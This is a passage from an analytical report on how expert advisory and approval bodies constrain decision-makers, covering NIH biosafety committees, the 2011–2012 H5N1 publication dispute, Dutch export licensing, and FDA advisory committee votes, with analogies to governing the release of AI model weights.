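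Under the guidelines, a researcher may not begin work that needs the committee's approval until the committee has given it, and the institution must make sure that its researchers comply. The provisions on institutions and committees contain no procedure for a university president to approve a project that the committee refused, though they do not explicitly rule it out. A president who did so would put the university in breach of its grant conditions, so in practice the refusal stands.

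Some universities have filled the gap. Under the University of Maryland, Baltimore's charter, *Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2026), the president may disapprove a project that the committee has approved but may not approve one that it has not. If even one member votes against a project for a serious reason, such as believing that the risk outweighs the scientific benefit, the president receives a written minority opinion and can still stop the work.

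Federal law applies the same rule to the institutional review boards that protect human research subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* (45 CFR 46.112) lets an institution's officials review and forbid research that its board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved" by the board. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a nearly identical rule, eCFR's *Review by institution*, for the studies it oversees.

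If an institution's officials cannot approve a project that the board has refused, the project needs approval from both, and either can block it. This rule makes sense if a mistaken approval does more harm than a mistaken refusal, as it may when a volunteer can die in a trial that should never have begun. It also protects the board from the most obvious form of pressure, because an official who wants the grant cannot approve the project in its place. The drawback is that nobody else at the institution can correct an unreasonable refusal, so the researcher has to revise the proposal or persuade the board's members.

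Officials still have indirect ways to influence the result. Under the *Administrative policy regarding institutional biosafety committee* at Kent State University in Ohio, the vice president for research appoints the committee's members and approves its charter. An official with that power cannot reverse a refusal but could choose more accommodating members next time. In Baltimore, the biosafety officer appoints the members in consultation with the committee, and the president appoints only the chair and vice chair. That is a better safeguard, although the biosafety officer is also a university employee.

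### The national panel that only advised

NIH also set up a national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, in 1974. The panel advised the NIH director and could not itself approve or forbid anything. For years its most visible work was reviewing proposals for gene therapy, in which doctors put new genetic material into patients. Researchers had to send their trial plans to NIH, and the panel discussed some of them in public.

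NIH (2019) ended the submissions and the panel's review of individual trials. It argued that the FDA already regulated these trials and that no other area of clinical research had to report to two agencies. NIH renamed the panel the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and asked it to discuss emerging biotechnologies in general.

Of the 43 comments on the proposal, few supported or opposed it entirely. Some respondents feared losing a public forum while gene editing was raising new questions. Others wrote that local committees lacked the expertise to assess clinical trials and relied on the national discussions. Some wanted the committees to keep the option of asking the panel for help, especially with trials in children. NIH answered that local committees had always had to review these trials and could bring in outside experts when needed. It wrote that claiming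 they could not do so without the national panel "undermines the authority of the IBC" (institutional biosafety committee).

NIH was right that an advisory panel adds little legal protection once a regulator with binding authority reviews the same trial, but this did not answer the objection about expertise. A committee with full authority to refuse a trial may have no member who would notice a reason to refuse it. The national panel provided knowledge that many local committees could use, and its public meetings let outsiders see the arguments. Local committees did not have to post their minutes online for another six years.

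The panel was also easier to remove than the local committees. Some respondents argued that its functions were better protected in the guidelines than in a charter. NIH replied that a charter was the normal place for those functions and took them out of the guidelines. The local committees kept their approval power in the same revision, though NIH could in principle change that too, since it writes the guidelines.

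### The draft biosafety policy of August 2026

NIH now proposes to replace the guidelines. NIH (2026) released a draft policy on 19 August and accepted comments until 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a presentation from February, scheduled the final version for the fall and listed a goal to "empower" the committees.

The guidelines apply to work that uses a particular technique, recombinant DNA, whereas the draft would apply to work based on its hazards. Committees would still have to review work with genetically modified organisms, except plants, and would also have to review work with toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease), and unmodified disease-causing microbes. The draft would also cover any institution that receives NIH funding, even if none of it is for recombinant research.

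An institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance that it will comply, renewed at least every four years, before it could do any research under the policy. NIH could restrict or withdraw that approval, which would let it stop work across an institution without first going through the institution's grants one by one. That power would still depend on the institution wanting NIH money.

The draft rules would give committees somewhat more discretion and less work. NIH's (2026) table comparing the old and new rules shows that a single member or a small group could approve lower-risk projects on the committee's behalf, which the present rules do not permit. Committees could also lower the containment for moderately dangerous microbes without asking NIH, and for more dangerous ones if NIH had already approved the change. They would have to publish their minutes and incident reports in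 a standard format and keep them online for at least five years.

The draft meets the biosafety professionals' requests only in part. ABSA International had asked NIH to define the role of the institutional official responsible for biosafety, but the draft only requires each institution to describe its lines of authority and leaves the details to the institution. NIH also wants more consistency with the boards that review human subjects research, but the draft has no equivalent of 45 CFR 46.112, which lets officials block research a board has approved but not allow research it hasn't approved. Each university would still decide whether to adopt such a rule. Adding it to the draft would take one sentence and would protect committees at universities less careful than Baltimore's.

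### Dangerous gain-of-function research

A separate policy covers gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for the kind it calls dangerous. Such research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The policy replaces a series of rules that began in 2012, during the dispute over whether to publish two papers on bird flu.

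An experiment that could, but would not necessarily, lead to one of these outcomes counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after a multistep review.

1. The researcher states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition, and the institution certifies the application.

2. If it may, the researcher and an institutional review entity, a new body of at least five experts, write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. They write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk if the agency is considering the project for funding. The plan must change the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place.

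3. A single national body, which the policy calls the independent third-party review body, examines the file and sends the funding agency a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.

4. The agency decides.

The ban on funding is binding, but neither review body has a stated power to refuse. The institutional body writes its assessment with the researcher whose work it is assessing, and the policy only encourages institutions to include local residents. The national body's recommendation is meant to inform the agency's decision. An agency that disagreed could fund the project if it was willing to maintain that the work was not dangerous gain-of-function research. In legal terms, consulting the national body is mandatory, but agencies do not have to publish their reasons for departing from its recommendations, which the body must report to the public each year.

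A university could have two panels reviewing the same experiment, with the one that considers the larger risk holding less power. If the work involves recombinant DNA, the biosafety committee must still approve it and can stop it on grounds of containment. The new entity considers whether the knowledge or the organism could cause a disaster, then passes its findings to the funding agency, which decides. This division is defensible because the question is partly one of values, but the agency may also want the research done.

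The definitions matter a great deal because researchers are the first to apply them. The national body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declare that the policy does not apply. A researcher who finds that an experiment may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognize or report such work can cost a researcher or institution its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

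Infectious disease and biosafety experts warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the policy's restrictions on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. NIH is keeping potentially dangerous gain-of-function work paused until its own requirements are in place. University of Michigan's *IBC Policies & Guidelines* gives November 2026 as the date for agencies' guidance and January 2027 as the date for institutions to begin carrying out the policy.

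The ban does not cover purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping this research everywhere in the United States would take legislation. Universities with federal life-science funding must report privately funded work of this kind every year. The policy strongly encourages institutions without federal money to set up equivalent oversight but does not require it, though it warns that failing to do so may count against them if they apply for federal money later. A private laboratory that never intends to apply can do the experiment without consulting either panel, unless some other law covers the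 organism.

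## The 2011–2012 dispute over publishing bird flu research

The federal rules on gain-of-function research grew out of a dispute over two papers about bird flu. The scientists had already finished the experiments and sent the results to journals when a US government panel first reviewed the papers in October 2011. The panel could only advise on what to publish, and published results, like released model weights, stay public.

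### The two papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus seldom infects people and rarely spreads between them, but it has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That figure may be too high, because people with mild infections may never see a doctor. Health officials wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread easily among humans. NIH paid two groups to find out, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Each group produced a form of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu spreads in people. Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science* and Kawaoka his to the British journal *Nature*.

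Experts had reviewed the work before it began, but only for laboratory safety. The Dutch government licensed Fouchier's genetic experiments after consulting a scientific commission. Health minister Edith Schippers told the lower house of parliament in a letter that this review had not considered whether the research or its publication was desirable (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, NIH did not know that the results could be misused until the researchers submitted their manuscripts.

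Fouchier had already described his results in general terms at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so only the details could still be withheld.

### The first recommendation

Officials on the White House national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services. The department turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of scientists, lawyers and security specialists that the government had created in 2004. The board advised on research that could do harm as well as good, but it had no power over authors or journals. According to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014), it had ruled on only one earlier case, a 2005 study of the 1918 flu virus, and had quickly supported publication.

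This time all 23 members voted to recommend withholding some of the content. On 20 December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the government to find a way to share those details with scientists and health officials who needed them. The department agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors as what NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) calls "non-binding recommendations".

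Both journals held the papers back. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make the virus spread more easily among mammals. NIH (2012) promised that US agencies doing or funding such work would observe it too. The researchers later extended the moratorium and ended it in January 2013.

### Why everyone waited

The board's advice had practical force because publication depended on very few people. Two journals had the papers, and one public agency had paid for both projects. The authors wanted the recognition of publishing in *Science* or *Nature*, so they had a strong reason not to post the details themselves. According to Schippers, they accepted the advice under protest.

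In 2003, when officials were considering new legal requirements, many journals volunteered to screen papers for information that could be used in weapons. Waiting a few months to publish in 2012 was consistent with that promise and may have helped prevent legislation.

The editors kept their freedom to publish, though. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that *Science* would omit details only if the government produced a written plan for giving them to every responsible scientist who asked. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favored full publication, and its editors later ruled out removing key details from any future paper.

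In 2005 the same department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The journal published it anyway, arguing that open inquiry makes the public safer. That request came from officials, whereas a unanimous expert board supported the one in 2011. The board's standing probably helped, but the 2011 request was also easier to accept because it asked editors to leave out details rather than drop a paper.

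The resulting hold was not legally binding, and either journal could have ended its part at any time. It delayed Kawaoka's paper by more than four months from the announcement and Fouchier's by about six, although Dutch licensing accounted for part of Fouchier's delay.

### Why the board reversed itself

On 16 and 17 February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva of 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries. They concluded that the benefits of full publication outweighed the risks, but wanted a plan for explaining the research to the public first. They also saw legal and diplomatic obstacles to sharing the details selectively. Under an international agreement, countries that provide flu samples are supposed to share in the benefits of research on them. A country whose scientists could not see the results might stop sending samples.

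The US health department at first stood by the board's advice. NIH then asked Kawaoka and Fouchier to revise their manuscripts to include information raised in Geneva, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some further scientific clarifications. The health secretary and the NIH director accepted both recommendations in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

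In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority judged that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. It also cited new field data suggesting that knowing the mutations could help officials monitor the virus in animals and people. The majority worried, too, that other countries would think the United States was withholding vital health information. Members heard some of the evidence in confidence, including a classified security briefing, so outsiders could not check all of it.

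Kawaoka credited the change to a better understanding of what his work meant for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp the more practical explanation that the government had found no good international way to get the missing details to the people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on".

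The board did not rank its reasons, so it is unclear how much weight it gave Berns's point. The point must have mattered, because the December advice depended on a system for restricted sharing that did not exist. Without that system, leaving out the details meant keeping them from health officials as well as terrorists. In March the members were reviewing clearer manuscripts, but the compromise they had recommended was also no longer available.

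### The dissenters

The six dissenters disagreed with the majority on the central question of fact. They thought Fouchier's revised paper would "immediately and directly" enable misuse, since the altered virus appeared to spread through the air and to be as harmful as its parent strain. They also doubted the benefits. The virus might evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory, so looking for these mutations could distract from more important ones. They also thought the existing monitoring system could not detect a dangerous strain in time anyway.

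One of them, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, also objected to how NIH had run the meeting. His letter to the agency leaked in April, and CIDRAP News, which his own research center publishes, summarized it in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He wrote that the choice of agenda and speakers "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not allege a sinister motive. He complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that nobody involved in front-line monitoring of the virus spoke. He called the security briefing incomplete and close to useless. Fouchier had also told the meeting about a result that was not in the manuscript, and Osterholm expected the board to face the same question again.

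According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected the charge. She wrote that NIH had asked the board to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its advice on the originals. She said members had received the draft agenda more than a week before the meeting, and she could find no comments from Osterholm. She also said he had presented some of the views he called missing. She added that officials from the US agriculture department and the WHO had spoken for the people who monitor the virus, and that many members had found the security briefing helpful.

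Patterson's reply is a good answer to the suggestion that NIH fixed the result. Osterholm had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, so the new material evidently persuaded some of the critics too. Her reply is weaker on conflicts of interest. NIH had paid for the experiments, and its staff organized the meeting where the board would decide whether to recommend publishing the papers. The director of the NIH institute that had funded both groups sat on the board as a non-voting member and could join the debate.

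Another dissenter, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich, proposed in *H5N1* (2014) a presidential commission with its own staff and budget that could call its own meetings and set its own agenda. The agency that had funded a project would have only a limited part in discussing it. She left open whether the commission's guidance should bind funding agencies, perhaps with an appeal to a cabinet secretary, and how anyone would enforce it. Her main concern was independence, which Kennedy, the General Electric lawyer, had also wanted for the reactor committee in 1962.

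Ehrlich also described how secrecy hurt the board. Its members had sworn confidentiality, partly to avoid spreading the details, so they could not correct inaccurate leaks or answer critics who had never read the manuscripts. A panel reviewing dangerous capabilities in an AI model would have the same difficulty, though it could still publish its votes and general reasons, as the board did in March.

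### The Dutch export license

The Dutch government, unlike the American board, could require a license before the manuscript went from Rotterdam to *Science*. European Union rules require a license to export certain goods and technology that could help someone make weapons, including dangerous microbes, and the government decided that these rules covered the manuscript. Slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva, posted by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), describe the license as the only instrument the government thought it had.

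In April 2012 Fouchier said he was prepared to publish without permission, Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't*. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied for permission under protest.

The government then consulted experts at a meeting at the foreign ministry on 23 April. Thirty specialists in health, science and security attended, along with the authors, representatives of both journals and officials from several countries. Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for the license, told the Tweede Kamer that the meeting was not supposed to reach conclusions or make recommendations. He granted the license four days after the meeting. A politician who had to answer to parliament therefore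 held the power to refuse, and the experts had less formal influence than the American board.

Erasmus challenged the license requirement in court. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled that the government had been right to demand a license. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment, ruling that the lower court should not have taken the case because Fouchier had applied for his license and received it. The appeal court did not decide whether sending a paper to a journal counts as an export.

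Erasmus had got the unfavorable judgment thrown out, but the license requirement remained. That October, in answers to parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*, 2015), the government maintained that the ruling left the system intact and that researchers must check before publishing whether they need a license. To have a court settle the question, a scientist would have to be refused a license or publish without one.

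The license requirement was binding, but it worked by threatening punishment. Fouchier could have emailed the manuscript and faced prosecution later, but convicting him could not have made the information secret again. Each government's power was also limited to its own territory, so the Netherlands could not have prevented Kawaoka from publishing, and the United States could not classify research done in Rotterdam.

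### Moving the decision to an earlier stage

American officials responded to the dispute by trying to identify such work before it produced results, as Epstein (2025) describes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. A policy issued during the board's March meeting told agencies to review research with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If a project's risks were too great, an agency could classify the work, end its funding or ask the researchers to leave details out of their papers. NIH checked the 381 outside projects it was funding that used these agents and found 10 of concern, seven of them on flu.

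In 2013 the health department adopted a stricter rule for experiments that could make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. The funding agency could pay for such an experiment only if reviewers above its level approved the proposal, and it could still turn down a proposal they had approved. The department could not make a journal withhold a paper, but it could make the reviewers' refusal binding on its own grants.

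Funding decisions were a sensible place to put the binding power, since a grant is easier to withhold than a finished result. But privately funded research falls outside that power, and reviewers cannot always foresee what an experiment will show. The equivalent for AI would be a review before training, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

### Could advice hold back model weights?

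The 2012 hold on publication depended on the journals, which the Congressional Research Service recognized as a weakness. A foreign journal might accept a paper that American journals had agreed not to print, and scientists could increasingly reach a wide audience online without a journal. Fouchier and Kawaoka had professional reasons not to publish without one.

AI developers have fewer reasons to wait than the flu researchers did. A company can post its model's weights on its own website, and if a hosting service refused to carry them, the company could use another service or a file-sharing network. Most large developers also do not depend on a public research agency for money. If a panel advised such a company to wait, the company would wait only if it cared about its reputation, feared legislation or had already promised to. Those pressures helped in 2012, but they are weakest when a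 rival is about to publish a comparable model.

A dependable hold on releasing weights would therefore have to rest on a rule or an enforceable commitment. A government might require export licenses for weights, as the Dutch government did for a manuscript, but licensing would still work only by deterrence and only on companies within that government's reach.

Model weights are also easier to use than the flu papers were. Repeating the flu experiments took skill and a laboratory even with the full papers, which is partly why the board could argue about whether publication would enable misuse. Someone who downloads weights needs only a computer that can run the model and perhaps some fine-tuning to remove its safeguards. A panel would therefore have less reason to assume that practical obstacles would protect the public after release.

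Developers have an advantage that the government lacked in 2012. One obstacle to the board's first recommendation was that no agency would run a system for restricted access. An AI company often runs one already, since it can offer a model through its own servers or give the weights to vetted partners first, as Z.AI did. A panel could therefore advise against full release without asking the company to withhold everything. Offering the model through the company's servers would keep the weights private, but giving them to partners carries a risk that the board would have recognized, because a single leaked copy would make them public.

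## How often the US Food and Drug Administration overrules its advisers

The biosecurity board reviewed too few papers to show how often a decision-maker follows expert advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked its committees to vote on hundreds of medicines, and researchers have compared those votes with the agency's later decisions. The FDA follows most of the votes, but it has approved about a third of the new drugs that a committee voted against, usually after a long delay.

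### How a drug committee meeting works

The FDA doesn't have to consult outside experts about a drug and usually hasn't, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. It mostly asks them about important new types of medicine or hard decisions, such as whether to approve a drug that patients badly want but that may do little for them. FDA (2026) calls its cancer drug committee "discretionary" in the notice renewing it. The FDA's advisers therefore have a weaker legal position than the reactor committee, whose report the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must have before it licenses a new plant.

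Each committee has permanent members, who serve for several years, and temporary members, whom the FDA adds for a single meeting. Most are doctors and scientists from outside the agency, and a few represent patients, consumers or industry. The company and the FDA's staff present their evidence, usually in public, and members of the public can often comment. The committee members then vote on the FDA's questions and explain their votes.

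The FDA's leaders decide after the vote and can go against it in either direction. In 2019 they approved selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, although the cancer advisers had voted 8 to 5 to wait for the results of another trial.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings held between 2008 and 2015. It compared the committee majority's answer to one main question from each meeting with the FDA's action. The two differed in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those the FDA was more restrictive.

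The breakdown in Brennan (2019), *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, shows that the FDA was slow both to approve new products and to restrict old ones. Of the 62 decisions in which it was more restrictive than its advisers, 48 were refusals of new products that a committee had supported, and 29 of those products later won approval. The FDA was less restrictive than its advisers 21 times. Eight of those decisions were approvals of new products, and 12 concerned safety measures, such as a new warning on the label, that the FDA had not taken within a year. The sample had only 27 meetings about safety measures, so the FDA departed from its advisers in nearly half of them.

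The FDA disagreed with its advisory committees more often when the committee was divided. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found no link between disagreement and media coverage, members' conflicts of interest or public speakers' statements.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 (88%) of the 298 cases where the two could be compared. When they differed over a new drug, the FDA had usually approved it against its advisers' vote.

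Much of the contrast comes from how long each team tracked the FDA's decisions. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross looked at what the FDA had done within a year, whereas Daval and colleagues also followed the drugs until November 2022. The longer period changed their figures for new drugs.

| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
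| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. After a year, the FDA had gone against favorable and unfavorable votes at about the same rate. By 2022 it had approved nearly every drug the committees supported and a third of those they opposed.

Many of the later approvals overruled the advisers only in a weak sense, because companies had had time to collect new evidence. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median time to approval was 74 days after a favorable vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one. An unfavorable vote was often followed by a long delay rather than a permanent refusal, but it may not have caused the delay, since those drugs presumably had weaker evidence to begin with.

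The committees seldom saw the new evidence. The FDA asked for a second vote on only eight new drugs, six of which had lost the first vote. All six won the second, and the agency approved all eight. It approved the 20 others in the table without going back to the advisers. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* suggests that the FDA avoids reconvening a committee before a controversial reversal to protect its reputation. That may be right, but the counts don't show the agency's motive.

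More recent figures are similar until 2025. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that the FDA acted in line with 75 of 88 drug votes (85%) within twelve months. In 2025 it went against three of seven votes, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved Zusduri and Blenrep after unfavorable votes and rejected SI-6603 after a favorable one. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement for 2020 to 2024 at 16%. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, since one different decision would have moved the 2025 rate by 14 percentage points.

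### Why a high adoption rate does not prove influence

The FDA chooses which drugs the committees see. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee before approval fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. The rate at which the FDA followed its committees' advice stayed fairly steady over the same period. If the agency stopped asking about drugs on which it expected opposition, that rate would rise while the advisers' influence fell. If it instead consulted only on its hardest cases, it would probably meet more disagreement than on ordinary drugs, so the published rates may understate how far the experts and the FDA agree in general.

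Even when a case reaches a committee, the FDA and its advisers may agree for several reasons. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the agency, that they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the agency may organize the committee to favor the decision it wants.

On 29 July 2026, the FDA's cell and gene therapy committee voted 9 to 3 against deramiocel, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). The FDA had already rejected the treatment once, and its staff had written in the briefing documents that it missed its main goals, a finding its maker, Capricor, disputed. In November the agency rejected it again, citing weak evidence and "serious data integrity violations", including changes to the statistical plan after the fact (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).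 A study of adoption rates would count this as advice followed, but the FDA might well have made the same decision without the meeting.

The next day the same committee voted 10 to 3 for RP1, a melanoma treatment that the FDA had rejected twice, and the agency approved it a week later. *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the advisers had disputed the arguments of the FDA's own scientists, so the committee's advice is much more likely to have changed the outcome in this case. But the commissioner and the head of the FDA's biologics center had both left since the second rejection. Their successors, who had called the meeting, may have been more willing to approve RP1 whatever the committee said.

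The agency's control over who votes is a separate problem. Temporary members filled half the seats in the meetings that Chaudhry and colleagues studied. In the week of the July votes, the cell and gene therapy committee had only four permanent members, and the FDA could wait until two days before a meeting to name the rest, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*. Earlier that month another panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids), although *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) describes a lack of substantive evidence for their benefits and safety. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favored the change. The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

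None of this proves that officials chose members to get a particular answer. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the FDA's later action matched the majority vote of temporary members in 87.5% of meetings and of permanent members in 80.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their data end in 2021, before the recent upheaval at the agency.

### Aducanumab

The best-known override concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the American company Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. After examining more data, the company concluded that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined more slowly. The other trial showed no benefit.

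In November 2020 the FDA asked its neurology advisers whether they could reasonably treat the successful trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. On 7 June 2021 the agency still granted the drug accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect sign of benefit while the company runs another trial. The sign was that aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. FDA officials had told the advisers that they were not using amyloid in this way, so the committee never voted on the argument the agency used to approve the drug.

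Three of the committee's members resigned within days, including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later co-wrote the study with Daval. He had a personal reason to care about overrulings, but the study's counts come from public records. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* attributes part of the outrage to how unusual the decision was. The consultancy 3D Communications found only six approvals against a committee's vote between 2017 and 2022.

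In July 2021 the FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked the health department's inspector general to examine contacts between agency staff and Biogen. Staff of two House committees reported in December 2022, after their own inquiry, that the FDA had failed to document some of these contacts. They also criticized the FDA and Biogen for preparing a joint briefing document for the advisers. They recommended better procedures but had no power to punish anyone.

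Hospitals and insurers did more to limit the use of aducanumab. Several hospital systems declined to give it, and in April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen had set the price at $56,000 a year and then halved it, but few patients received the drug. In January 2024 the company announced it was giving up aducanumab, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. It also ended the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit, so the trial never showed whether the advisers were right.

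Biogen sold less of the drug than it had hoped, and three advisers resigned. The FDA had kept the final decision, as the argument for advisory panels requires, but the officials who approved the drug faced little consequence beyond public criticism, and none is known to have lost a job over it.

The committee's vote had no legal force, but because it was public, it gave hospitals and insurers a reason to look harder at the approval. They could act on their doubts because every prescription was a new decision. People can download a model's published weights without going through any comparable intermediary.

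### Fewer meetings in 2025 and 2026

Marty Makary became FDA commissioner in spring 2025. Three years earlier, he had called the agency's failure to consult its vaccine advisers about a booster "a slap in the face to science". The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings between Trump's return to office and September 2025, compared with 22 in the same months of 2024. Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's biologics center, canceled a meeting on deramiocel planned for July 2025.

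That September George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said he wanted to "get away" from committee votes on individual drugs. He told KFF Health News this was mainly because the meetings took companies and the agency a great deal of work and had become redundant now that the FDA published its letters explaining why it had rejected a drug. He would still have consulted committees on general questions, such as which outcomes a Duchenne trial should measure.

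The workload is real, but the drug industry's trade association defended the committees as "an important resource". The letters are a poor substitute for meetings. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, pointed out that a letter explains a decision already made, whereas a meeting invites advice beforehand. The FDA also sends these letters only when it declines to approve a drug, so they would not have explained the approval of aducanumab. Robert Califf, a former commissioner who sometimes disagreed with the committees, thought they helped FDA staff as well as the public. He had once suggested that the committees might do better to discuss products without voting.

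Tidmarsh's idea of asking committees general questions is a good one. In 2020, for example, the FDA would have done well to ask whether removing amyloid is enough evidence for an Alzheimer's drug. But general advice cannot show how the agency will apply it to a product that a company and its patients are pressing it to approve.

Tidmarsh partly retracted his remarks and resigned in November 2025. The FDA held no advisory committee meeting on a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when its cancer advisers considered two AstraZeneca drugs. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* gives several possible reasons for the gap, including staff losses, rapid leadership changes and tighter rules on members with industry ties. In the meantime, Makary convened handpicked expert panels on hormone therapy and antidepressants, which critics called one-sided.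 One critic, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, said the public had no chance to review or comment on the materials for the hormone panel.

Makary resigned in May 2026. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more meetings, and the July votes followed. In September the FDA began a nationwide search for new members and described the committees as a "cornerstone" of its work (FDA, 2026). Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, and the health department named Sara Brenner to replace him (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Brenner can continue the meetings or let them lapse again, because the FDA still decides which drugs its advisers review.

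## US health panels whose advice the law makes binding

The FDA can set aside its advisers' votes because no law attaches a consequence to them. The US Preventive Services Task Force and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices also review evidence and vote, but Congress requires insurers and government programs to pay for much of what they recommend.

### How the Task Force's grades came to bind insurers

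The Department of Health and Human Services created the Task Force in 1984 to advise on preventive care, such as cancer screening. Its 16 members are unpaid doctors and researchers who serve four-year terms. They choose a topic, review the evidence, take public comments on a draft and vote on a grade. An A means they are highly certain that a service has a substantial net benefit, and a B means they are at least moderately certain that it has a moderate net benefit. The other grades are for services with little or no net benefit, or with too little evidence to judge.

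Nobody had to act on these grades for 26 years, until the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most health insurers to cover any service graded A or B at no cost to the patient. More than 40 services have qualified, including diabetes screening, nicotine patches and statins to prevent heart disease. The health secretary sets how long insurers have before they must cover a newly graded service, with a minimum of one year.

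Congress did not list the services itself, so a vote by the Task Force's 16 volunteer members can change what insurers across the country must pay for. Insurers may still cover a service that receives a low grade. The 2010 law also described the Task Force as "independent" and required that its members be free of political pressure "to the extent practicable".

### The Appointments Clause challenge

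Braidwood Management, a health and wellness company that insures about 70 employees, did not want to cover certain drugs. In 2020 it and other objectors sued, arguing that the Task Force's members had not been properly appointed.

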